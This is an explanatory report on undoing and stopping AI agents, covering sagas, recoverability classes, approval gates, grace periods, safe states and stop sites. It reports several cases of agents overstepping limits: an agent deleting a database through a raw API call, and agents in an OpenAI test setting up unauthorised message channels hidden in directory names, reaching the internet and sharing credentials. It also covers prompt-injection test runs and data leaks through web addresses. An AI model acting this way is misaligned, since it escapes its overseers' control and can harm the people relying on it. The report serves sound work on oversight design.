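Snapshots and soft deletion work on data that one party controls, so a task that involves several companies needs another method. Within a single database, programmers can group changes into a transaction, which the database completes entirely or not at all. To do this, the database may block other programs from using the records involved until the transaction ends, so a long transaction can delay many short ones.

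In *Sagas* (1987), Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of short ones, called a saga, so that other work can run between them. If the saga cannot finish, the database system runs compensating transactions to amend the completed part. Software engineers later adopted the method for tasks that span separate systems, where no single database can lock all the data. If a step fails, the program compensates for the completed steps in reverse order, as The Main Thread's *The Saga Pattern* explains.

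In this invented example, an agent arranges a trip to a meeting on an island. It has to book a flight, a hotel and the ferry, then email the hosts with the arrival time. At 10:00 it buys the flight for 400 dollars. The airline gives a full refund within 60 minutes of purchase and charges 150 dollars to cancel after that. At 10:05 the agent books the hotel for 300 dollars, with free cancellation until the day before arrival. At 10:10 it finds that the ferry is full and that there is no other way to reach the island. It cancels the hotel and then the flight, finishing at 10:15.

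| Step | Compensating step | What it restores | What it does not restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Flight | Cancel within the free hour | The 400 dollars and the airline's empty seat | The use of the money until the refund arrives, and the old fare if the price has risen |
| 2. Hotel | Cancel free of charge | The 300 dollars and the hotel's empty room | Any guest the hotel turned away in the meantime |
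| 3. Ferry | None, because the booking failed | – | The time spent trying |
| 4. Email | None, because the agent never sent it | – | – |

The guest was lost because of how sagas are designed. Each step's changes become final when that step finishes, so other people can see and act on them before the agent knows whether the whole task will succeed.

The order of the steps matters. The agent emails the hosts last because it cannot make them forget the arrival time, and they might have arranged a dinner around it. It should have tried to book the ferry first, because that booking was the most likely to fail, and a failure then would have left no earlier steps to compensate.

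An agent also can't always tell whether a step has failed. Suppose the ferry company's website stops responding just after the agent submits the order. If the agent tries again, it may buy two tickets, and if it gives up, it may leave behind a ticket that nobody cancels. A user who starts the whole trip again could double-book every part of it. *Fault Tolerance and Data Consistency Using Distributed Sagas* raises this danger about a similar booking service. A common remedy is to attach a unique number to each order so that the seller's system can recognise a repeat. Cancellations need unique numbers too, or a repeated request might cancel something else.

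Compensation itself can fail. Suppose the agent keeps trying to book the ferry until 10:50 and only then starts cancelling, but the hotel's system is down. Working in reverse order, the agent retries the hotel until it gets through at 11:05, then cancels the flight five minutes too late, which costs 150 dollars. Reverse order is necessary when one step can't be undone until a later one has been. These two cancellations are independent, so the agent should have sent both at once or started with the flight, which had the shorter recovery window.

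If the hotel's system stays down for days, the agent cannot complete the saga. Garcia-Molina and Salem could promise that compensation would run because one database system controlled every step, but nobody can promise that for an independent hotel. The firm therefore needs a list of outstanding compensating steps and a person responsible for following up by phone.

### Sorting actions by how recoverable they are

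Requiring a person to approve every action would be safe but slow, and without any approvals the system would rely entirely on its undo mechanisms. Waghmare and Sufi propose five classes of action to help decide when to ask for approval. The examples here come from the island trip.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Changes nothing outside the agent | Act | Search for flights |
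| R1, restorable | Someone with the authority can restore the exact earlier state | Act, then notify | Edit a private draft itinerary after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance | Book a hotel with free cancellation |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | Give a colleague access to the travel account |
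| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate for the effect | Never act without explicit authorisation | Email the hosts |

The budget for R2 could spare users many interruptions. For instance, a traveller might approve up to 150 dollars in total cancellation fees and let the agent make any bookings within that limit.

Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes: idempotent, reversible, compensable and irreversible, which correspond roughly to R0, R1, R2 and R4. (Here "idempotent" means that an action changes nothing, though it usually means that repeating the action has no further effect.) Zhai and colleagues classify a sent email as compensable, while Waghmare and Sufi classify it as R4. The stricter label is safer for a gate, since a correction does little good if the first email disclosed a secret.

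Zhai and colleagues also define a reversibility ratio for a task:

*ρ* = (idempotent tools + reversible tools) / all tools available for the task

Suppose the travel agent has three search tools, a draft editor, three booking tools and an email tool. Four of the eight are idempotent or reversible, so *ρ* is 0.5. The ratio is easy to calculate before the task starts, but it is a crude guide to risk. Adding four search tools raises *ρ* to 8/12, or about 0.67, without making any booking easier to cancel. The ratio also ignores how often the agent uses each tool and how much damage the tool could cause.

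The classes are more useful for deciding how far to go back when a user changes their mind. Zhai and colleagues' rule finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instruction, keeps everything before it, and undoes what it can from that point on. If the traveller decides after both bookings that the hotel must accept dogs, the agent keeps the flight and rebooks only the hotel. If the traveller wants an earlier flight on the same day, the agent cancels the flight and then the hotel, even though the hotel booking is still fine. Zhai and colleagues prove that their rule finds the lowest-cost point to roll back to, under assumptions about how costs grow. The proof does not cover a plan that cancels one booking and keeps a later one.

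The rule was tested in 1,008 runs of DeepSeek-V3, with simulated tools and tasks that included planning an event and arranging travel. A separate copy of the same model graded the results from 1 to 5. Rolling back to the earliest conflict, as the rule requires, scored 3.07 and discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run. Starting again from scratch scored 3.17 but discarded 11.41 steps. Carrying on under the new instruction without undoing anything scored 2.78. The rule's advantage over carrying on is less convincing when the results are split by reversibility ratio, because carrying on tied with the rule at two of the four ratios and beat it at a third. The reduction in discarded work compared with starting again is much clearer than any gain in quality.

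### From a class to a request for approval

A gate is a program that checks each action an agent proposes before it runs. In Waghmare and Sufi's design, the gate looks up the tool in a registry, which assigns each tool a class based on the broadest effect it could have. The gate then checks the details of the request, since a tool that edits files may also have a harmless preview mode. A rule can lower the class only for a specific, safe form of request. A database command that starts with SELECT, the usual word for reading data, doesn't qualify on that basis alone, because it can also call functions that change things. The gate puts any tool it doesn't recognise in class R4.

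The gate can also change an action's class based on earlier events. Once an agent has read data, any action that could send data out goes into R4 unless its destination is on an approved list. A private file edit can drop to R1 if a backup program confirms before the edit that it has saved the old version. If the backup fails, the gate applies the original class. The gate refers anything in R2, R3 or R4 to a person and leaves R0 and R1 to any other rules the agent's software has.

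A gate can do more than require approval or block an action. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six responses: pausing, escalating to a person, narrowing the agent's permissions, modifying the request, deferring it until some condition holds, and rolling back an effect. For the island trip, a gate could change the flight request to a refundable fare, or defer the hotel booking until the ferry is confirmed. Either would be more helpful than having the traveller approve a purchase whose risks they may not know. Tallam measured decision times of a few millionths of a second, but tested only the core of the design, without a live agent.

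### Wrong labels

Many tools already carry labels describing what they do. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's provider declare whether it only reads data, whether it is destructive and whether it reaches outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi translated these declarations into their own classes and compared them with the registry for 481 tools. The classifications matched for 363 tools and differed for 118. For 61 of these, the difference changed whether the gate would ask for approval. Using the providers' labels, the gate would have skipped approval for 20 tools classified as risky in the registry, including 10 that the providers labeled read-only but the registry listed as irreversible. For the other 41, the gate would have required approval only under the providers' labels.

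MCP's labels cannot express compensation, so a refundable purchase looks either harmless or dangerous. The labels also come from the provider, who may be careless or dishonest. The MCP specification warns against relying on labels from an untrusted source.

The registry may be no more accurate. Waghmare drafted it with AI assistance, and Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had suggested. He gave 148 ratings, of which 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. The disagreement was worst in R1, where it matters most because the gate does not stop R1 tools. Sufi moved 30 of the 31 tools that the registry had placed there to classes that require approval. These results give little reason to trust an untested R1 label, although the review was not independent and some of the AI's suggestions contained errors.

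Testing can reveal conditions that a label leaves out. The registry classed saving a change in Git as R1, because a standard command reverses it. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, the command reversed an ordinary save, but not once a colleague had saved another change on top. It also failed when the agent's save completed a merge of two versions of the code, because it restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge had been in progress. A label limited to ordinary saves with no later save on top would have matched the results.

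The deletion of PocketOS's database shows a more serious gap. Deleting a volume through Railway's dashboard belonged in a different class from deleting it through the API, even though the action had the same name and target. The agent also sent the deletion as a raw web request from the command line. A gate that recognises tools by name would treat this as a command of unknown effect and ask for approval. That would have worked if the user read the request carefully, but coding agents run so many commands that users may well approve them all in advance.

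### How many mistakes the gate would have caught

To estimate what their gate would do in practice, Waghmare and Sufi applied it to 2,158 recorded runs from two public test suites. One plants malicious instructions in text that the agent reads, and the other simulates customer service for airlines, shops and phone companies. Of these runs, 1,209 contained no attack. Attacks succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of those. They compared the gate with two simpler policies: asking before every action that changes something, and asking only before severe ones.

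| Policy | Harmful actions it would ask about, of 29 | Requests for approval in the 1,209 runs without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only before severe actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before every change | 18 | 1,895 |
| Full gate | 29 | 1,904 |
| Full gate, treating web visits as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

The full gate caught 11 more harmful actions than asking before every change, but it also required 9 more requests. All 11 depended on how the gate treats web visits. Opening a web page looks like reading, but it sends the page's address to a server, and an attacker can have the agent put stolen data in that address. When the researchers counted web visits as ordinary reading, the advantage disappeared. The gain therefore came mostly from recognising this one way to leak data, and knowing which actions could be undone added very little.

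The classes also did not reduce the number of interruptions. In the runs without an attack, the gate would have requested approval for more than one in five of the agent's actions. Only 119 of the 770 successful runs in this group would have finished without a request. Saving a backup first, so that the agent could edit a file without approval, would have removed only one of 1,904 requests, because few of the recorded actions were private file edits that a backup can cover.

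The replay was also limited because the recordings all came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and no person was there to answer the requests. Someone who faces several requests a day about ordinary purchases may start approving them without reading, and would then approve the harmful one too. The results support watching for hidden leaks, but they don't show whether sorting actions by recoverability saves people much effort. That probably depends on how much of an agent's work involves things like drafts and private files.

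### Effects that undo does not reach

Little research on agents with long-term memory addresses undo. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information from one session to the next. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and 27 offered any form of rollback. The share of real products without rollback could be quite different, because the survey covers research papers, many of which present tests or memory methods that don't act on anything outside the agent.

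Even the count of 27 overstates progress on the hardest problem, which is undoing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. The count also includes correcting the agent's own memory and compensating for a half-finished task. Undoing outside effects is the rarest of the three, according to Ding and colleagues, and no change to the agent's memory can accomplish it.

Even an agent's own memory is hard to correct, because it can hold several copies of the same information. If a customer asks a firm to delete a home address, the agent may remove the record but leave the address in a summary it wrote last month and in its search index. Ding and colleagues found that existing methods usually delete one version of a record and leave the versions derived from it. Some methods only make old records less likely to come up, without deleting them. The agent can then still reveal an address that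 the firm believes it has erased.

Wrong information causes similar trouble once an agent has acted on it. If the agent's memory held the wrong bank account for a supplier, correcting the entry does not show which payments went to that account. To find them, the firm needs a record, made at the time of each payment, of the stored information the agent used. Ding and colleagues note that the main tests of agents' actions check whether an action was correct, but not whether the agent left enough information for someone to trace and undo it.

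Rolling back an agent can cause new harm. An agent restored to a snapshot from nine o'clock has no memory of the payment it made at half past nine, and may make it again. Waghmare and Sufi point to ACRFence, a system that records irreversible effects and uses the record to restrict what a restored agent may repeat. The firm must keep this record somewhere that the rollback does not affect.

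## Immediate and graceful shutdown

If someone cuts the power to the bill-paying agent's server just after it has ordered a payment, the agent may have no record of the order and pay the same invoice again after a restart. If the agent had first finished the invoice, recorded the result and cancelled the payment set for noon, the firm would know what had been paid and what had not. But the agent would have kept running for another minute or two, and if it was paying the wrong people, it could have sent them more money in that time.

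An immediate shutdown cuts a system's power, computation or access at once, whatever the system is doing. In a graceful shutdown, the system or something outside it first finishes, hands over or cancels the system's work in a set order. The grace period is the longest time this may take before someone forces an immediate shutdown.

### Stop categories and signals

Machine builders distinguished immediate from graceful shutdown long before AI agents existed. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises them for users of the company's robot arms.

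| Category | How the machine stops | Power afterwards | For use in an emergency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | It loses power at once | Off | Yes |
| 1 | Its motors bring it to rest under control | Off, once it is at rest | Yes |
| 2 | Its motors bring it to rest under control | On | No |

A category 0 stop is an immediate shutdown, and a category 1 stop is a graceful one. A category 2 stop is closer to a pause, because the machine stands still while its motors stay powered and ready to move it again. *Stop Category*, a guide from the sensor manufacturer wenglor, rules out category 2 stops in case of danger and reserves them for changes of operating mode, presumably because a fault could set a powered machine moving.

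For a robot arm, a graceful stop can be safer than an immediate one and still be very short. In an immediate (category 0) stop, each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may swing off its programmed path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. In a graceful (category 1) stop, the arm stays on its path, which is safer for someone standing just to one side. The manual for an ABB robot controller, reproduced in ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*, describes a category 1 stop in which the motors halt the arm and the power goes off after about one second.

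Cutting the power does not always stop a machine quickly. Schneider Electric, which makes industrial controls, describes this kind of stop, category 0, as uncontrolled. A heavy machine without a brake coasts until friction stops it, although its motor might have stopped it sooner if it still had power. Schneider Electric warns people to keep out of a machine's area while it coasts.

Programs can also be stopped gracefully or immediately. Kubernetes, widely used software for running programs across many servers, first sends a program SIGTERM, a signal to exit. The program can then finish its current request, save its data and exit. If it is still running when the grace period ends, Kubernetes sends SIGKILL, which ends it by force. The default grace period is 30 seconds, as Raveendran (2024) explains in a guide for the Cloud Native Computing Foundation.

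Those 30 seconds are a maximum. According to Google Cloud's *Kubernetes best practices*, Kubernetes moves on as soon as the program exits. The same 30 seconds must also cover any clean-up script that the operator has set to run first. If the script takes 25 seconds, Kubernetes will kill the program if it is still running five seconds later.

### Comparing the two stops

Suppose an agent is moving a clinic's patient records to a new system and has begun to misfile some of them. An immediate shutdown would leave the records split between the two systems, and staff would need 100 hours to sort them out. In a graceful shutdown, the agent would first finish its current batch and list the records that remain, and staff would need only 10 hours for repairs. But the graceful shutdown would take 10 minutes, during which the agent would keep misfiling records. There is also a one in ten chance that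 the graceful shutdown would fail and someone would have to force a stop.

Let *K* be the harm from an abrupt stop, *k* the harm from an orderly one, *h* the harm per minute while the system runs on, *g* the grace period in minutes, and *q* the chance that the orderly stop fails. An immediate shutdown costs *K*. Trying the orderly stop costs, on average,

*hg* + (1 − *q*)*k* + *qK*

The orderly stop is better when this is less than *K*, which rearranges to

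*hg* < (1 − *q*)(*K* − *k*)

The left side is the harm done while waiting. The right side is the damage that an orderly stop avoids, scaled down by the chance that the stop fails.

For the clinic, the right side is 0.9 × 90 = 81 hours, which over ten minutes gives a break-even of 8.1 hours of repairs per minute. If the agent is causing 5 hours of repairs per minute, trying the orderly stop leads to 50 + 9 + 10 = 69 hours of repairs on average, against 100 for an immediate shutdown. But if the orderly stop fails half the time, the right side drops to 45 and the break-even to 4.5 per minute, so the clinic should shut down the same agent immediately. A shorter grace period raises the break-even. If the orderly stop took one minute instead of ten, with *q* still at 0.1, the break-even would be 81 hours per minute, and an immediate shutdown would rarely be worthwhile.

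*q* is probably the easiest of the five numbers to get wrong. The clinic might estimate it from routine restarts, when the agent was working normally. But people usually want to stop an agent because it is malfunctioning, which makes an orderly stop more likely to fail, especially if it depends on the agent's cooperation.

The formula also treats the harm per minute as constant, but when a fault can spread, a low rate at the start is a poor reason to wait. Suppose the misfiling creates 1 hour of repair work in the first minute, and the amount added doubles every minute after that because other programs copy the errors. The starting rate is far below 8.1, but the total reaches 63 hours after six minutes, 127 after seven and 1,023 after ten.

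Correcting some of the other omissions would favour the orderly stop. The formula counts the full ten minutes even when the stop finishes early. If successful stops take four minutes on average, the agent's average running time is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6 minutes, and the break-even rises to about 17.6 hours per minute. But forcing a stop partway through an orderly one may do more damage than stopping abruptly at the outset. If the loss is 150 hours instead of 100, the original break-even falls from 8.1 to 7.6 hours per minute.

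A more serious problem with counting hours of staff time is that it ignores who is harmed, such as a patient whose allergy record has gone missing. An immediate shutdown often harms the operator, while letting the system keep running often harms someone else. An operator that counts only its own losses will therefore choose a graceful shutdown too often and set too long a grace period.

### Safe states

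The value of either kind of stop depends on the state in which it leaves the system. In a safe state, the stopped system does no further harm and can be left as it is. The EU's AI Act requires that a stop bring a high-risk system to a halt "in a safe state". An engineer can test a proposed safe state by checking what harm the system could still do in it and how long the state would last if the power failed and no one was there.

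Cutting the power to a chemical plant may not bring it to its safe state. Perez explains that the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material in check, so an abrupt halt can set off a runaway reaction or release toxic gas. For example, if a pump cools a heat-producing reactor and someone switches everything off at once, the chemicals already inside keep reacting with nothing to cool them. The operators have to stop the feed first and keep the pump running until the reaction dies down. Under US workplace safety law, even a court order halting an operation that poses an imminent danger must allow for the people needed to shut it down "in a safe and orderly manner".

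Engineers can also build the shutdown sequence into the plant. When sensors detect that pressure, for example, has crossed a threshold, a separate set of controllers closes valves to bring the plant to a defined safe state. In a common design, a loss of power or signal has the same effect. This design may have helped expose a 2017 attack on a petrochemical plant, where investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, built to reprogram the safety controllers. They found it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

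An aircraft in flight has no safe state until it lands. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, the US Federal Aviation Administration banned flights by the model on March 13, 2019, "effective immediately", but let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing. This kept people in the air a while longer in a model that the agency had just judged too dangerous to fly, but there was no better choice because the aircraft could not stop in midair.

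Passengers in a smoke-filled train carriage are usually better off stopping at a platform than in a tunnel. According to Perez, the passenger alarm on current British carriages applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations, it alerts the driver, who can carry on to the next platform. Passengers may mistake this graceful stop for no response at all. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station on the London Underground, and passengers pulled the alarm. It worked as designed, but nobody had told the passengers so. They saw little or no reaction and could not open the doors, so about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track.

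### Cars that stop in traffic

A driverless car that cannot continue its trip is supposed to reach a "minimal risk condition", which SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) point out in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* that this condition is not necessarily safe, because even the least risky position available may be too dangerous. Some of the same researchers had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another car behind it. Even this simple stop was unsafe under their assumptions about braking and reaction times.

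Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, consider a remote operator who must decide what to do with a car that has stopped. The operator can leave it where it is, return it to traffic, or have it drive slowly to a safer place, such as the hard shoulder. Staying in a motorway lane is dangerous, but moving is too, because the connection may drop halfway, a faulty car may swerve into the next lane, or other drivers may be confused when a car they expected to stay put starts to move. Kröger and Brettin do not quantify these risks, which depend heavily on the fault and the traffic. They do find a gap in the EU rules, which let the car leave its minimal risk condition only after a check confirms that the cause has gone. The rules do not cover how to get the car off the road if the cause remains. Taken literally, they might even prevent a faulty car from moving slowly to the shoulder.

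An attempt to reach a better stopping place made one crash much worse. On October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian, and a driverless taxi run by the company Cruise then ran over her. The taxi stopped, but about 0.05 seconds later, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), it began to pull out of the lane with the woman trapped underneath. It reached 7.7 miles per hour and dragged her 20 feet before slipping wheels triggered another stop. The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) describes the manoeuvre as an attempt to reach a minimal risk condition, and adds that remote staff connected only after it had begun.

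In the formula's terms, the designers had treated pulling over as the stop with the lower harm, *k*. That is usually correct after a side impact, but here it depended on the software knowing what the car had hit, and the software was wrong. An orderly stop generally requires more information to be correct than an abrupt one does, and a system in trouble may not have that information. After any collision with a person, the car should probably stay put by default until somebody has looked under it.

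Staying put causes its own problems when many cars do it together. In December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had about 1,000 cars there. Fortune (2025) reported that some of them stopped in the middle of intersections and other drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before they proceed. This safeguard had worked for small numbers of cars, but that day the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals and sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up and delayed the cars.

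Waymo then stopped the fleet in a more orderly way. It suspended the service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Even so, Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that tow truck operators said they had spent hours removing Waymo cars. It also warns that hundreds of frozen cars could block emergency crews after an earthquake or a fire. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the cars were blocking one another, so clearing the jam, like shutting down the chemical plant, could require following a particular order.

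On March 31, 2026, more than a hundred driverless taxis belonging to the Chinese company Baidu froze at once in Wuhan, some of them on overpasses and elevated roads. Passengers were stuck for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). The police suspected a system failure, and there were minor collisions but no injuries (Caixin Global, 2026). *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* (Insurance Journal, 2026) describes one passenger who needed more than a dozen calls over 30 minutes to reach customer service, which told him to stay in the car. Traffic made it too dangerous to get out, so after an hour he turned to the police, who had a driver move the car to a spot where he could leave it. Testing cars one at a time will miss the harm from a hundred of them stopping together, including the wait for help, even though stopping may have been the least risky course for each car alone.

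Driving on is still not the better default. A stopped car that blocks a lane is a nuisance and sometimes a danger, but a car that drives into deep water can drown its passengers. Quartz (2026) reported that an empty Waymo car stopped at a flooded road in Atlanta in May 2026. Earlier that month, Waymo had recalled about 3,800 cars because, on faster roads, a car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator. One car had driven into floodwater in San Antonio.

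A better approach is to avoid places where every available stop is bad. Kröger and Brettin suggest that a car should perhaps not drive itself on a road where its emergency stop would end in an unacceptable position, even if it can handle the road otherwise. Brettin and colleagues apply the same idea to remote driving. Suppose a car cannot get through some roadworks by itself, so a remote driver guides it, and then the connection fails. The remote driver can no longer stop the car properly, and the car's own driving system was not designed for these conditions. Brettin and colleagues propose allowing remote driving only where a dedicated onboard system can still bring the car to an adequate stop. This would rule out some useful trips, but it would settle the hardest decision in advance, when there is time to think.

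In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways because they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Freeways are also where stopping in a lane is most dangerous, but that was not the state's reason for the ban.

Railways have long had to protect stopped trains from the trains behind them. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, a guard whose train had stopped on the line had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, unless he reached a signal box first. On the way he clipped small explosive charges to the rail, which would go off under the next train's wheels and warn its driver. As trains became faster, this took too long, so railways turned to radio, telephones and electrical signals. A driverless car has no guard to send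 back, so it must rely on its hazard lights and on whoever is watching remotely.

### Keeping a stopped system stopped

A system may also start moving again after people believe they have stopped it. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary* describes such a case. On the evening of July 5, 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, about seven miles uphill from the town of Lac-Mégantic. Another engineer was to take over in the morning.

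A train has hand brakes, which hold mechanically, and air brakes, which need a compressor driven by a running locomotive. Railway rules required the hand brakes to be able to hold the train alone. The engineer set seven hand brakes and tested whether they would hold the train, but left the locomotives' air brakes on. The train stayed still, so the hand brakes falsely appeared to be enough. Without air brakes, it would have needed at least 17 hand brakes, and possibly as many as 26. The company's rules set a minimum of nine for a train of that length, so even a crew that met the minimum might have left the train insecure, and only a test with the air brakes released would have shown the problem.

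The engineer left the lead locomotive running, and it soon caught fire. Firefighters shut off its fuel and, following the railway's instructions, switched off the electrical breakers in the cab. This immediate shutdown was sensible for a burning engine, but it also stopped the compressor, and air leaked from the brakes at about one pound per square inch per minute. The leak was too slow to trigger the automatic brakes, which a faster loss of pressure would have applied on every car. Just before one in the morning, the train began to roll. It reached 65 miles per hour and derailed near the centre of the town, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

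The Board's *Investigation findings in the July 2013 rail accident in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec* (2014) lists 18 causes and contributing factors, so the missing hand brakes were not the only cause. But the train would have failed the simple test of a safe state, because it could not stay in place after losing power. Nobody who discussed its condition after the fire seems to have recognised this, and the track foreman the company sent to the scene had no background in operating locomotives. According to Perez, Canada's transport ministry responded by ordering railways to protect the cabs of unattended locomotives on main track against intruders and to remove the lever that sets the direction of travel. It also banned them from leaving loaded tank cars of dangerous goods unattended on main track with a locomotive attached.

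A stop can also end too early because the software no longer registers the reason for it. In May 2026, a Waymo car stopped correctly when a police officer directing traffic signalled it to wait. Passing vehicles then hid the officer. When the intersection cleared, the car moved off without permission and hit another vehicle, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese report on the recall that followed. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that Waymo had finished updating its cars' software by November 6.

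The 1898 rule book covered the same uncertainty. A driver who ran over one of the explosive charges and then saw no signal had to treat that as a sign of danger. Similarly, an autonomous system should treat an order to stop as in force until someone with authority withdraws it.

### Setting the grace period

The usual compromise is to try an orderly stop first and force one if that fails. Kubernetes does this with its two signals, and chemical plants with layers of protection. An operator responds to an alarm, an automatic shutdown acts if the pressure or temperature still crosses a limit, and relief valves and containment are the last defence. The later layers matter because people misread alarms. In 2014, operators at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, attributed high-pressure alarms to a familiar problem with condensed water. The actual cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical,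 and its release killed four workers.

For the same reason, the timer for a grace period should run outside the system that is stopping. A frozen program cannot enforce its own time limit. Kubernetes runs the timer itself and sends the second signal whether or not the program has responded to the first.

An operator choosing the length of the grace period needs to know how long orderly stops take, and can find out reliably only by carrying some out, including on a busy day with a lot of unfinished work. A longer grace period lowers the chance of failure but lets a faulty system run for longer. Suppose the clinic finds that 90% of orderly stops finish within 10 minutes and 98% within 20. Extending the grace period from 10 minutes to 20 cuts *q* from 0.1 to 0.02, which saves 0.08 × 90 = 7.2 hours of repairs on average. If the agent always ran for the full grace period, the extension would be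 worthwhile only if the agent caused less than 0.72 hours of repairs per minute. But if the agent stops as soon as it has finished, only one stop in ten uses any of the extra time, so the extension adds at most one minute on average. It is then worthwhile if the agent causes less than 7.2 hours of repairs per minute.

That makes long grace periods seem to have little downside, perhaps less than they really have. The agents that still haven't stopped after ten minutes probably include those with the worst faults, which may also be doing the most harm. It would be sensible to alert a person at ten minutes, so that someone can look at the agent before it uses the rest of the grace period.

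That person also needs the power to shorten the grace period. In Kubernetes, whoever gives the stop command can set a grace period that overrides the one in the program's settings (Katz, 2024, conference slides). This is reasonable for most programs because, although the operator who chose the original setting knew what an abrupt stop would damage, the person giving the command knows what the program is doing now. But the shortest grace period for a graceful stop is one second, which is nearly the same as an immediate shutdown, so only people who may order an immediate shutdown should be allowed to shorten the grace period.

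Lengthening a grace period should be harder than shortening it. Each extension lets the suspected harm continue, and whoever requests it often profits from keeping the system running. An operator given a week's grace period could accept a shutdown order and still run the system much as before during that week. A firm upper limit prevents this if the operator cannot raise it alone.

Some systems also need a lower limit on the grace period. Nobody should be able to shorten the grace period of an aircraft in flight to less than the time it needs to land, however alarming the fault. A driverless car at motorway speed may need a minute or so to reach the shoulder, and cutting its power during that minute would probably do more harm than the fault. The lower limit should therefore be the time the system needs to reach its nearest safe state. That time changes as the system moves, and may be several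 minutes for a car in a long tunnel with no shoulder.

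## Stopping an AI agent that runs in several places

A grace period is useful only if the stop at the end of it reaches everything the agent is running, and the firm with the bill-paying agent controls only some of what its agent is running.

### The six stop sites

Perez lists six stop sites, and a halt at any one of them leaves something going.

| Stop site | Who usually controls it | What a halt there achieves | What carries on |
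|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The developer | The program gets nothing new from the model | The program may still carry out instructions it already has |
| Tool connections | The operator | The program can no longer use that tool | The program may try again, or reach the same result with another tool |
| The program's server | The operator or a cloud company | The program stops running | The program can start again on another server |
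| The model's servers | The developer | The model stops answering requests | The program keeps running, and so do the orders it has sent to tools |
| Computing chips | The chip maker or a regulator | Nobody can run the model on chips they cannot get | Chips already in use, because export controls cover buying them and not running them |
| Power supply | A utility or data centre | The equipment there goes off | Everything the agent has set in motion elsewhere |

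A developer can cut off the model's output for one customer by refusing that customer's requests. Switching off the model's servers affects every customer, so it is a poor response to one firm's faulty agent. Cutting the power is even less selective and can corrupt the logs of what the agent did. The most practical places for a small firm to stop an agent are the tool connections and the program's server, because the firm can usually act on those without asking the developer.

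Perez adds in a note that the July 2026 incident at OpenAI revealed another site, the channel through which agents communicate. The agents that OpenAI was testing could install software from an internal server called Artifactory. From May they also used it to leave one another messages and to reach the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents' activity crashed the server on July 4. The security team closed one route to administrator rights, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server, which happened to wipe the messages. The tests then resumed. On July 8, the day OpenAI finished rebuilding the server, agents regained internet access through it and set up a new message board, with messages encoded in directory names. Two days later they were sharing credentials for Hugging Face.

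The repair dealt with one server, and OpenAI then restarted the tests with the same model. Another team had noticed the messages and the internet access in late May, but the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board. If they had known, they would have had good reason to keep the tests halted.

### Following one agent through a stop

Suppose the firm's bookkeeper discovers at ten o'clock that the bill-paying agent is sending money to some wrong accounts. At that moment:

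- The program has just sent the bank an order to pay 4,000 dollars and has had no reply.
- The bank is holding another payment, which it will make at noon.
- A scheduler on the program's server starts a new round of invoices every hour.
- A helper agent, which the main agent started at 9:50, is emailing suppliers to ask for missing invoices. It runs on a different server, with another developer's model and its own email password.

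If the developer blocks the model, the main agent can't choose any new payments. But the bank still handles the two existing payments, and the program may send the 4,000-dollar order again without calling the model, because it received no reply the first time. The helper also keeps sending emails.

Shutting down the program's server instead would prevent the repeat order and the hourly rounds, unless the cloud company's software restarts the program automatically, as it often does. The shutdown would not affect the helper or the bank. Revoking the agent's bank login would prevent new orders but not the noon payment.

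The firm therefore has to act at several sites. A defensible order is:

1. Block all outgoing actions by the agent and anything it has started, using a gate or network control that they cannot change.
2. Revoke their credentials and end their open sessions.
3. Turn off the scheduler, automatic restarts and the ability to start helpers.
4. Stop the helper.
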